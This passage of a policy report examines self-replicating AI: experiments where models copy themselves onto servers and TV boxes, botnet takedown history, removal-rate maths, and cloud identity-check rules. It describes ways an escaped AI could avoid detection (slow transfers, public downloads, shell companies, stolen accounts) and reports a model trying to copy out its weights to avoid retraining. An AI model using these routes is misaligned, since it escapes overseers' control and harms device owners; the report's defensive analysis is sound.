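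Small models failed Anthropic's test although Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already copied itself, but Palisade split the work between two agents and needed only one working copy per run, on a powerful chip. The Toronto team likewise got good results from a modest model by surrounding it with helpful software. Anthropic's date depends on a general measure of AI ability, so it could be too late if somebody builds better software around today's small models.

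Even a capable small model would be slow on such hardware. Anthropic estimates that setting up a new copy would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter model. It expects the number of copies to double over days. By comparison, an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

The copies would also be weak. Anthropic considered a population the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. At 15 devices per model, it could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to that of roughly 40 H100 chips. That is two and a half times what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, and a company could buy the same capacity for about $1.25 million at 2025 prices. The estimate assumes the devices are television boxes. A population that also captured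 gaming computers would have more capacity, but it would still become difficult to remove long before it became powerful.

### The right defence depends on the host

Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's admission that nobody knows what form replication will take. A model might spread slowly across insecure devices like a "digital slime mold", move quickly through data centres like a skilled hacker, or cheat people out of computing credits, and each would call for a different defence.

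| Where the copies run | Evidence from these experiments | What the copies depend on | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | Palisade's small Qwen model reached three new servers in under three hours | Scarce, expensive machines | Compute monitoring and server security |
| Household devices | A model ran on television boxes, very slowly | Large numbers of poorly protected devices | Device security and quarantine |
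| A model rented from an AI company | No test of spread | An account, and money or a stolen login | The company closing the account |

Compute monitoring would be most useful against copies in data centres, because powerful chips are few enough to track. But a list of who owns or rents the chips would not reveal a hijacked server, since its legitimate owner would still be on the list. Detecting the hijacking requires noticing that the server is doing work its owner never ordered. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show models spreading through commercial data centres. Palisade's experiments did use data-centre hardware, but the researchers had prepared the machines.

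A register of AI chips would not include television boxes, so the defences for such devices are rules for manufacturers and action by internet providers. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic favours measures including automatic security updates, longer support for old devices and an end to default passwords. The United Kingdom already bans default passwords that are easy to guess. Internet providers can also quarantine an infected customer by limiting the connection to a few approved websites and showing instructions for cleaning the device. Providers did this successfully against Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that caused large outages in 2016.

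*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes AI agents that can copy themselves without copying any model weights. These agents use a company's model over the internet, so they only have to copy their own text files. The company can disable every copy that uses its service if it can tell them apart from its customers.

These hosts can also occur together. Anthropic warns that a self-copying AI would have "no centralized point to shut off", but in its own spreading test, switching off one server would have stopped GLM-5.2. In the Toronto design, only five of the 33 machines had chips that could run the model, and the rest depended on them for reasoning. Defenders facing a mix of machines should therefore look first for the ones that run the model. Those are fewer and more powerful than the rest, so compute monitoring is useful even when most infected machines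 are household devices.

An AI preparing to take control of the world probably needs far more computing power than two million television boxes can provide, at least until small models become much better, so it would have more use for data centres. Securing and monitoring data centres is therefore worthwhile whether one expects a viral or a decisive catastrophe, but better passwords for household devices would help much more against a viral one.

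### Copying quickly makes the copies visible

Models are large files, which gives defenders an advantage they lack against ordinary worms. A self-copying model has to send several gigabytes to each device that will run it. If it splits itself across several devices, they also have to exchange data constantly while it runs. Both kinds of traffic are unusual for household devices.

A replicator can reduce these signals by slowing down. Suppose the model takes up five gigabytes. Sending it in an hour uses about 11 megabits per second, roughly as much as streaming two high-definition films at once. Sending it over a week uses less than a tenth of a megabit per second, which few people would notice. But the slower transfer adds about a week to the days a new copy already needs to set itself up, which gives defenders more time to remove it before it makes another. Whether slowing down helps the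 replicator depends on how closely anyone is watching.

Devices could avoid the problem by downloading the model from a public website instead of from one another, and some agents in Palisade's experiments did this without the researchers suggesting it. Downloads from a popular website look innocent, but the website's operator could notice a pattern. A population could also put the model on only some of its devices.

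Copying is hardest to detect in data centres, where companies move large models and start new AI servers every day. These machines would also give copies the most power. The Palisade team estimates that each copy would take 30 to 60 minutes on such hardware, while companies typically take ten days to discover an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report the team cites. To spot copies, data-centre operators would need to know in detail what their own systems normally do.

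The trade-off also depends on the AI's goals. A system competing with other copies, or with a team that is removing it, has a reason to spread quickly, while one preparing a single decisive move can stay small and grow slowly. Alarms based on heavy traffic would catch fast-spreading systems more often, which makes them a better defence against a viral catastrophe than against a decisive one.

### The critics of the October post

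In the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that getting a small model to run on the television boxes is not a security crisis. He found the technical work interesting but saw "vendor exaggeration".

Anthropic has interests at stake. It filed to go public soon after the post appeared, and open-weight models compete with its products. Freedom Bunker, a site openly hostile to the company, argues that the post builds a case for restricting Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. Canal thinks AI companies are more likely motivated by fear that their competitors will be reckless.

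Palisade and the Toronto group both found that models could spread, and neither sells AI models, so a commercial motive would not explain their results. There is also evidence of GLM-5.2's abilities from outside Anthropic. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Martin's criticism fairly describes the television boxes, but it does not answer the concern about how fast small models are improving.

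Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, told Engadget that self-replicating AI is real and on its way, but that Anthropic did not demonstrate it. He objects that a true worm puts a complete working copy of itself on each machine, whereas in Anthropic's tests one model was split across many machines and another installed something different from itself. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on most machines that takes orders from elsewhere in the network.

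If he is right, the copies would be less independent than the viral model assumes, and defenders could disrupt many of them by finding the machines that control them. His objection applies less to the Palisade experiment, because the Qwen model transferred its complete weights to each new server.

Bailey also disputes how new the danger is. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each kind of chip. AI could take over that work, so attacks would take less human effort but would not be fundamentally different. He therefore recommends familiar measures such as repairing flaws, isolating devices and using good passwords. Guan and colleagues agree with much of this and suggest dividing networks into small sections and using AI to find flaws before an attacker does. However, they warn that repairing one flaw at a time will not stop a worm that can look for others.

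The two sides disagree more about urgency than about what to do. Both see ordinary security work as the main remedy. It has been the remedy for decades, but television boxes still ship without effective protection against unauthorized access.

### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments included a defender to repair machines, cut off infected devices or hunt for copies during a run. They measured how well models spread when left alone, so the results cannot show whether a population of copies would grow or die out once people started removing it.

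The tests also did not require the copies to support themselves. Copies on rented servers would have to keep paying their bills, and copies on hijacked devices would have to survive restarts, updates and owners who discard the devices. Anthropic's models also did not retrain themselves, which Bailey thinks an AI botnet would have to do to change its form the way some existing worms do. Without that ability, a defence that worked against one copy would be more likely to work against the rest.

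The researchers instructed the models to spread, so the experiments measured ability. Evidence is mixed on whether a model would try on its own. The Palisade paper cites a study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

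This gap in the evidence may not matter much for a viral catastrophe, because a criminal can tell a model to copy itself and then lose control of the copies. It matters more if the danger is an AI that waits before acting, because AISI would have seen no attempts from that AI either.

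## What botnet takedowns show about removing software that spreads

The self-copying experiments included no defenders, but defenders have been fighting criminal botnets for more than twenty years. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that criminals control, usually without the owners' knowledge. Police, security companies and internet firms have become good at cutting criminals off from these machines. They are much worse at removing the malicious software afterwards, which they would have to do if an AI spread in the way the viral model describes.

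### Central control is a weakness

In the simplest botnets, every infected machine contacts a command server for instructions. The malicious software contains the server's address as an ordinary web domain name, and CyberScoop explains that investigators can disrupt the entire botnet by seizing that name. They need legal authority and the cooperation of the company that registered it. The number of infected machines makes little difference.

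Emotet, which criminals used to plant ransomware and other malicious software on Windows computers, shows how much defenders can do once they control a botnet's servers. In January 2021, after about two years of investigation, police from eight countries took over several hundred Emotet servers in an operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency. German police then used the captured system to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet in April. Few takedowns have been as thorough, yet Emotet returned in November. Its main operators were still free, and they rebuilt it using machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled.

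Kimwolf is the network of television boxes that Anthropic used as a yardstick for its hypothetical AI population, and its operators prepared for a takedown. It grew out of an older botnet called Aisuru in October 2025 and held more than two million devices by January. Its operators rented it out for attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 American investigators used warrants to seize the domains and servers behind Kimwolf, Aisuru and two rivals, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. More than 20 companies and organisations helped, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf.

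The seizure came about five months after Kimwolf's launch, which is quick for an international police operation. But unknown parties had already taken down its command domains at least three times in December, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*, and the operators had learned from this. *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* (Bada, 2026) notes that a new version had been running since February, before the seizure. It finds its command server through a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers, so no registrar can hand the address over to the police. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that it also has a backup route. The new version still depends on a command server, which investigators can seize if they find it, but they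 have lost the easiest way to disable the botnet.

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. Its infected machines pass instructions to one another, so removing any one of them achieves little. Defenders have to map the network and then "sinkhole" its machines, which means redirecting them, group by group, to a computer the defenders control.

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that began in 2003, lasted until 31 August 2026. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that its operator could reach as many as a million machines at its peak, and that Europol considered it one of the hardest systems to dismantle. According to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike sinkholed the botnet while authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary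 and Romania moved against the domains linked to it. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is now working with internet providers to find the infected machines and tell their owners.

Twenty-three years probably overstates the design's advantage, because a botnet can also survive by attracting little attention. SocksEscort, a network of hijacked home routers, lasted about 16 years even though it relied on servers that police could seize. Police did not act until March 2026, when they took 23 servers and 34 domains, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*.

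AI copies could be harder to stop than Sality. A machine in Sality's network was useful to criminals only while it received instructions, so defenders only had to cut it off from them. An AI copy that runs its own model could keep operating without instructions. Defenders would have to clean or disconnect every machine, unless most machines in the AI botnet were controlled by a few, as Michael Bailey expects.

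### The machines stay infected

Conficker is the best-documented case of what happens to infected computers after a takedown. It began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw it used. Infected computers checked a new list of web domains every day for instructions. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered the domains before the criminals behind Conficker could. When the criminals lengthened the daily list from 250 domains to 50,000, the group persuaded domain registries around the world to block them.

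The criminals eventually abandoned the botnet. Nobody seems to have caught them, and Cluley writes in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that, as far as he knows, Microsoft never paid its $250,000 reward. Containment still succeeded, because the criminals lost the use of one of the largest botnets ever seen.

The infections lasted much longer. More than six million machines were still in the botnet in April 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, counted nearly a million infected machines six years after the working group cut the criminals off from the botnet. If the two counts are comparable, the number fell by about 30% a year, or 0.1% a day, and some of that decline must have come from owners discarding old computers.

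Australia, Germany and Ireland tried to speed this up with national programmes to help people clean their computers, but the Dutch researchers found no evidence that such programmes had any effect. Countries differed mainly because of their general level of technology and how much unlicensed software people used. Computers that nobody cleans remain open to other attackers. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of the leftover machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet that police had already shut down.

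The latest big takedown left behind software that is even harder to remove. In late October 2026, Google, five other companies and Japan's National Police Agency shut down the servers behind XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million devices, most of them Android television boxes. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reports that Google also took legal action against the command systems of more than a dozen other malware families, which by Google's estimate cut criminals off from at least 10 million further devices. Yet the backdoor is still in the boxes and reinstalls itself after a restart. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) cites the security company Trend AI's view that the only remedies are a fix from the manufacturer or platform, or a new device.

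XCPE did not spread by itself. Google says that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built the access point into the boxes and sold it to criminals, so the case is evidence about removal but not about growth. Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) reports Google's warning that one-off takedowns won't fix the problem because the criminals quickly move to new tools.

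Authorities are better at removing malicious software when it is on fewer machines. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that American authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers in November 2026. They blame the software for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States. If AI copies needed data-centre chips, a clean-up might look more like Gootloader's than XCPE's, with a limited number of servers whose owners have staff to look after them.

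### How fast removal has to be

The number of infected machines grows at the rate of spread minus the rate of removal. Call the spread rate s and the removal rate r. While plenty of vulnerable machines remain, a starting population N₀ becomes

N(t) = N₀ × e^((s − r)t)

after time t. The population shrinks whenever r is larger than s, which is the same condition as each copy setting up fewer than one new copy before defenders remove it.

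If an infection doubles every three days when nobody interferes, s is ln 2 / 3, or 0.231 per day. To hold the number of infected machines steady, defenders must clear 1 − e^(−0.231), or about 21%, of them every day. If they clear 25% a day, the number changes by a factor of 1.26 × 0.75 = 0.945 each day and halves in about 12 days. If they clear only 15%, it still doubles about every ten days.

| Doubling time with no removal | Share defenders must clear each day to hold the number steady | Result if they clear 25% a day |
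|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9% | Halves in about 4 days |
| 3 days | 21% | Halves in about 12 days |
| 1 day | 50% | Doubles in under 2 days |
| 75 minutes | 99.9998% | Almost no effect on growth |

Anthropic expects the number of self-copying models on household devices to double over days, which would be slow enough that removal could work. But Conficker's clean-up, at 0.1% a day, was about 200 times too slow to keep up with a three-day doubling time. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had much reason to hurry over a dead botnet, but it does show how slow clean-up is when it depends on individual owners.

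The 75-minute doubling time in the last row is for Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras and routers. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* by recording its scans for new victims across 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. The doubling time is best read as an average over those 20 hours, since sixteen doublings would turn one device into about 65,000. Growth was very fast for the first few minutes and much slower afterwards.

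The supply of easy victims probably limited Mirai at first, since no clean-up effort can remove half of all infected machines every 75 minutes. The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. In late November 2016 a variant began using a flaw in home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its customers' routers, and by the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 devices were still infected.

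The decline was uneven across networks. Telefónica Colombia, the worst-affected network, lost 98.5% of its infections between September and February. It and two other providers, in Vietnam and Brazil, accounted for about 30% of the worldwide fall. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some network operators acted against Mirai, though they could not observe what the operators did. Restarting a device also removed Mirai, so removal was unusually easy as long as the device was not reinfected.

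These figures suggest that takedown capacity should be built around network operators rather than public campaigns like those against Conficker. When Mirai first plateaued, the hundred worst-affected networks contained 79% of the infections. A government could not persuade millions of owners to clear a fifth of all infected devices in a day, but it might be able to get a hundred companies to quarantine their customers. The companies would need the legal powers and technical systems before an outbreak began.

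Mirai never had a decisive takedown. Its creators pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2017, but they had published the code more than a year earlier. By the end of the study, there were 33 separate groups of command servers with no shared infrastructure. The four botnets that authorities disrupted in March 2026 were all Mirai variants, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). Arrests can stop a group of criminals, but the software they published remains available to everyone else, as would an open-weight model that somebody had adapted to spread.

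### Hardening and the law

Modest hardening is very valuable against a slow outbreak because it lowers the spread rate. If a worm picks targets at random, securing half of the vulnerable devices halves the rate at which it finds new ones. A three-day doubling time becomes six days, and defenders need to clear only 11% of infected machines a day, instead of 21%, to stop the growth. Defenders already clearing 25% a day would halve the number of infected machines in four days instead of twelve.

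Securing vulnerable devices does less against a fast-spreading worm than against a slow one. Lengthening Mirai's doubling time from 75 minutes to three days would require a 58-fold cut in its spread rate, which means securing about 98% of vulnerable devices. Securing half would roughly halve the number of devices a worm like this could ever infect, but the worm would reach them within hours or days, before anyone had organised a clean-up.

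The main legal tool for hardening is product security law. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom's product security regime has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to avoid universal or easily guessed default passwords, give people a way to report flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The password rule targets the weakness that Mirai used. But the regime sets no minimum support period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one.

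The European Union's broader Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital components, including software. It requires manufacturers to ship them in a secure configuration and fix flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively using and send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties are due to apply from December 2027.

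Both laws mainly affect new products, and old devices stay in use for a long time. Suppose people replace a seventh of their devices each year. A rule that starts in December 2027 would then take about four and a half years, until the middle of 2032, to cover half of the devices in use. The machines that stayed infected with Conficker suggest that the last few per cent would take far longer.

Rules of this kind are also designed for careless manufacturers, whereas Google accuses Videostrong of being the attacker. Some of the XCPE boxes were certified models, and Google says the company obtained certification by hiding its code and loading the malicious part only after a customer first switched the box on, which a password rule would not prevent. Google has since tightened its own checks, and it wants retailers and distributors to demand independent security audits from the factories that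 supply them. The EU law also makes importers and distributors partly responsible. For cheap television boxes, this may matter more than the duties on manufacturers, because a European court can enforce the law against an importer.

### Where the comparison with viruses fails

The equation above treats the spread and removal rates as fixed. In real outbreaks they change as each side learns, and so far people have done the learning. Kimwolf's operators redesigned their command system after the December takedowns. When the security company Synthient exposed Kimwolf's way of spreading in January, the botnet slowed somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity found that several other botnets then copied the method. An AI that could find new ways to infect machines on its own, as the Toronto worm did in the laboratory, would raise the spread rate s while defenders were still trying to raise the removal rate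 r, and it might do so in hours instead of weeks.

A mathematical biologist who writes as alexwasburne similarly argues that self-replicating programs are not new, but that an AI model can do far more than older viruses, which followed simple programmed instructions. It could, for example, write a persuasive message for each victim or switch to a different route when one fails. Bailey is more skeptical, and told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against hardened devices.

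Both could be right, because even an adaptable worm that can exploit fifty different flaws can't use them on a device that has none. But adaptability makes partial hardening less effective than it was against Conficker, which relied mainly on a single flaw.

A spreading AI could also differ from botnet operators in motive. Gavin Reid of HUMAN Security, which took part in the XCPE operation, told Help Net Security that takedowns work by raising criminals' costs and weakening their incentives. Conficker's creators gave up when the botnet became more trouble than it was worth. Police can also arrest operators or frighten them into stopping. An AI that spread for its own purposes would not be doing it for profit and could not be imprisoned. If its copies had to rent servers, defenders could still cut off their money, but that would not stop copies on hijacked machines, which would pay no rent.

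Takedowns have had mixed results even against botnets run by profit-seeking humans. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that police action has affected the number of attacks but that the attacks have become more intense. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, called the situation a "merry-go-round" in comments to CyberScoop.

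The biological comparison also misleads about recovery. People who recover from an infection are often immune for a while, but restarting a camera to remove Mirai leaves it as vulnerable as before. Removal without repair therefore has to continue for as long as any infected machine is still scanning for vulnerable devices. In Germany, the router infections subsided because Deutsche Telekom repaired the flaw.

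Some of the differences favour defenders, mainly because AI models are large and take days to set up on cheap hardware. Other botnets would also already control many of the devices that are easiest to infect. Mirai shut down rival infections on the devices it captured, and the four botnets of 2026 were competing for the same victims.

### Little help against a decisive move

Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe has good reason not to be reassured by this record, because takedowns are slow compared with attacks. The largest attack attributed to Aisuru and Kimwolf, in November 2025, lasted 35 seconds, and the seizure came four months later. That delay was acceptable because the victims recovered and the seizure was meant to prevent further attacks. If a single attack were decisive, a takedown after it would come too late.

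The targets were also easier to find than a careful AI would be. Edwards says that criminals often launch big attacks to advertise the size of their botnets, but an AI preparing one decisive move would have no reason to advertise. It would be more like SocksEscort than Kimwolf. SocksEscort had lasted 16 years and had only about 8,000 routers by February 2026, while Kimwolf had two million devices and lost its servers within six months. Two cases are not much evidence, but they fit the earlier calculation that a small hidden population is much less likely to be detected.

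Some of the skills behind takedowns might still be useful in that situation. Synthient worked out from the outside how Kimwolf was spreading, and Trend AI counted XCPE's infected devices before the servers went down. People who can do this might find an AI's hidden copies while it is still too weak to act decisively.

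## Identity checks on people who rent computing power

An AI can rent machines instead of hijacking them, but then it has to become a cloud company's customer. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, warns in AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) that once an AI runs on hardware outside its developer's control, the developer can't switch it off. The cloud company could, but it has little reason to look closely at a customer who is paying the bill.

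Identity checks are meant to establish who is renting computing power. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, while American cloud companies typically ask new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

The American plan for identity checks began as a measure against human hackers. Foreign criminals and spies were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reporting on the training of large AI models.

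The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, took on the work. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in a draft rule. Cloud companies would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses. They would verify only foreign customers, including any foreigner who controlled a customer company or owned at least a quarter of it. The draft set no minimum size and covered free trials. Companies would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

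Providers could choose how to verify identities, and BIS decided against requiring national identity numbers because it thought this too burdensome. The draft also required providers to tell the government whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS left the technical threshold for later.

BIS has not finalised the rule, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as a proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The authority to check foreign customers comes from Trump's own earlier order. He extended the national emergency behind that order for another year in March 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register, so BIS could probably still finish the part on foreign customers without a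 new law.

### A rule about Chinese companies instead

In November 2026 BIS issued a different rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent the chips they are barred from buying. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

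BIS tried milder measures first. In May 2025, it told suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company trained models for Chinese firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China only if the buyer checked who would use the chips remotely.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, most of them under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals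 roughly 760 H100s.

Linked data centres count together, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that companies already providing such remote access have 90 days to get a licence.

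The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. According to National Law Review, BIS also now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

The new rule is almost irrelevant to an escaped AI. An AI that rented fifty chips in the name of a company in Ohio would be far below the limit, and its supposed headquarters would be in a country the rule doesn't cover. BIS has pursued the old draft's concern about foreign access to computing power but hasn't finished the draft's checks on ordinary accounts.

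### A design for very large customers

Three months before BIS published its draft, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed much deeper checks on far fewer customers. The checks would start at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. A customer above that threshold would name its directors and owners, supply their identification numbers and explain what the computing power was for.

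Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures to apply the threshold. Egan and Heim recommend warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Anyone who reached 100% without passing the check would lose access. The government could also make access conditional on following safety rules, such as keeping the finished model secure.

Egan and Heim's scheme covers training models, and they leave running finished models for later work. Yet in a footnote they imagine an AI that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power, and they want cloud companies to make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Their threshold is far too high to catch such an AI quickly. By the usual estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would take a single H100 running at half speed about 1,300 years. A thousand copies of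 an AI, each on its own H100 and all using the same customer name, would set off the first warning only after about eight months.

As a remedy, Egan and Heim suggest that the government could use Trump's 2021 order to require light checks on all cloud customers and keep thorough checks for the largest customers.

### An AI tries to rent a machine

Suppose BIS had put its 2024 draft into force and an escaped AI with some money wanted a server.

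| How the AI gets a machine | What the draft required | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account in an American name | Contact and payment details, without verification | Records it |
| Opens an account in a foreign name | Verification of identity | Slows it, or stops it if it has no convincing identity |
| Uses a shell company | Names of the owners, and verification of foreign ones | Slows it |
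| Takes over somebody else's account | Internet addresses used to log in | Records it |
| Rents from a foreign reseller of American cloud services | Verification by the reseller | Slows it if the reseller complies |
| Rents from a foreign cloud company | Nothing | None |

An AI that has money would have little trouble paying for computing power. But its copies may draw on the same funds, so records of where the payments came from could lead investigators from one copy to the others.

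Identity checks are more difficult, and the models AISI tested in 2025 had trouble with them. The draft's main weakness is that an AI posing as an American would not face an identity check. BIS asked for comments on whether companies could tell foreign customers from American ones using the information they would collect, and left open whether customers could start using machines before verification was complete. Palisade estimates that a copy needs at most an hour to set itself up, so even a one-day grace period would allow several rounds of copying.

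A shell company would have to name the people who own or control it. An AI using one would need a person willing to pose as the owner, or false documents for an invented one. Egan and Heim suggest that officials investigate some customers themselves, which is practical for the few companies that buy enormous amounts of computing power but not for everyone who rents a server.

An identity check does not stop someone who uses a stolen account, because the real owner has already passed it. The owner may notice an unexpected bill, or the cloud company may notice unusual activity, but neither depends on the check.

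The draft would have given a cloud company that learned of malicious activity through a foreign reseller 30 days to close the accounts and drop the reseller. A population of copies that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so the accounts would have to close long before the deadline to limit the spread. The draft did not cover foreign cloud companies, and it exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American ones.

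Overall, the draft would have done more for record-keeping than for prevention. Records are useful in a viral catastrophe because investigators could trace and close accounts while copies of the AI were still spreading. In a decisive catastrophe, records help only if someone examines them before the AI makes its move.

### Watching large runs or small rentals

Compute monitoring can mean watching for a few enormous training runs or for many small rentals. Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe mainly wants to monitor the training runs, because the danger begins when a company creates a sufficiently capable model. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 in three months takes about 5,200 H100s running at half speed. Orders of this size usually go through a sales team, as Egan and Heim point out, so a government could demand evidence of safety before training starts.

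Someone who expects a viral catastrophe needs to know who is running existing models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it would need at least thirteen. Many ordinary start-ups rent that many. To find AI copies among these customers, cloud companies would have to look for groups of accounts with the same source of money, or for customers who rent a new server whenever an old one closes. They would also have to share information with each other, since copies could rent from several companies at once. American competition law may restrict this, although Egan and Heim mention a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

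John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told AP that the idea of AI models popping up around the world is "completely unrealistic", because the most capable ones need massive data centres and few places can host them. However, GLM-5.2, one of the most capable open-weight models, can run on thirteen chips, far fewer than a massive data centre holds. Still, if he is right that suitable machines are scarce, they are easier to monitor.

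A rule written for one of these purposes can fail to serve the other. A threshold based on training wouldn't cover a thousand copies of an AI running on a thousand rented chips. If every cloud customer had to prove their identity, the government would learn nothing new about OpenAI or Google, and the rule wouldn't cover a company that trained a dangerous model on its own chips. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this gap by requiring chips to be declared no matter who owns them, and Egan and Heim raise the possibility of covering in-house computing too.

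BIS's 2024 draft had a part for each purpose, though neither was designed with an escaped AI in mind. The identity checks applied to small rentals and the reports to large training runs. The reports covered only foreign customers, so an American company could have trained even the most dangerous model on rented chips without triggering a report.

Checks on small rentals could still help against a decisive catastrophe if the AI needed to prepare on machines its developer wasn't watching. A slow, careful AI can avoid alarms triggered by heavy traffic, but it still has to open an account. It also has time to acquire a good false identity, so the checks would help most against an AI in a hurry.

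### Agents that rent their reasoning

Personality self-replicators are agents that copy only their own text files and use an AI company's model, so they can spread without AI chips of their own. An agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, gets its character and instructions from files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The model GLM-5.2 is about twenty million times larger. To copy itself, the agent puts its files on a cheap server and starts the framework there.

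The 2024 draft would have applied to the cheap server, but probably not to the agent's account with the AI company. It covered services that let customers run software they choose, and a customer who only sends questions to a model can't do that.

The AI company has a more powerful control, since it can close the account. It can also look for other copies by searching its traffic for the same instructions, which the agent normally sends with its questions. This is difficult because many of its customers' legitimate agents use the same framework and similar wording.

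Model developers can shut down agents of a given ability only until open-weight models reach that ability. When OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, only the most advanced models could keep an agent going through long tasks, so a few companies could have shut down almost any population of such agents. But open-weight models are not far behind. By CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.6 about four months after that model's release. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so an agent that loses one account can look for another provider, perhaps in a country where nobody enforces the rules.

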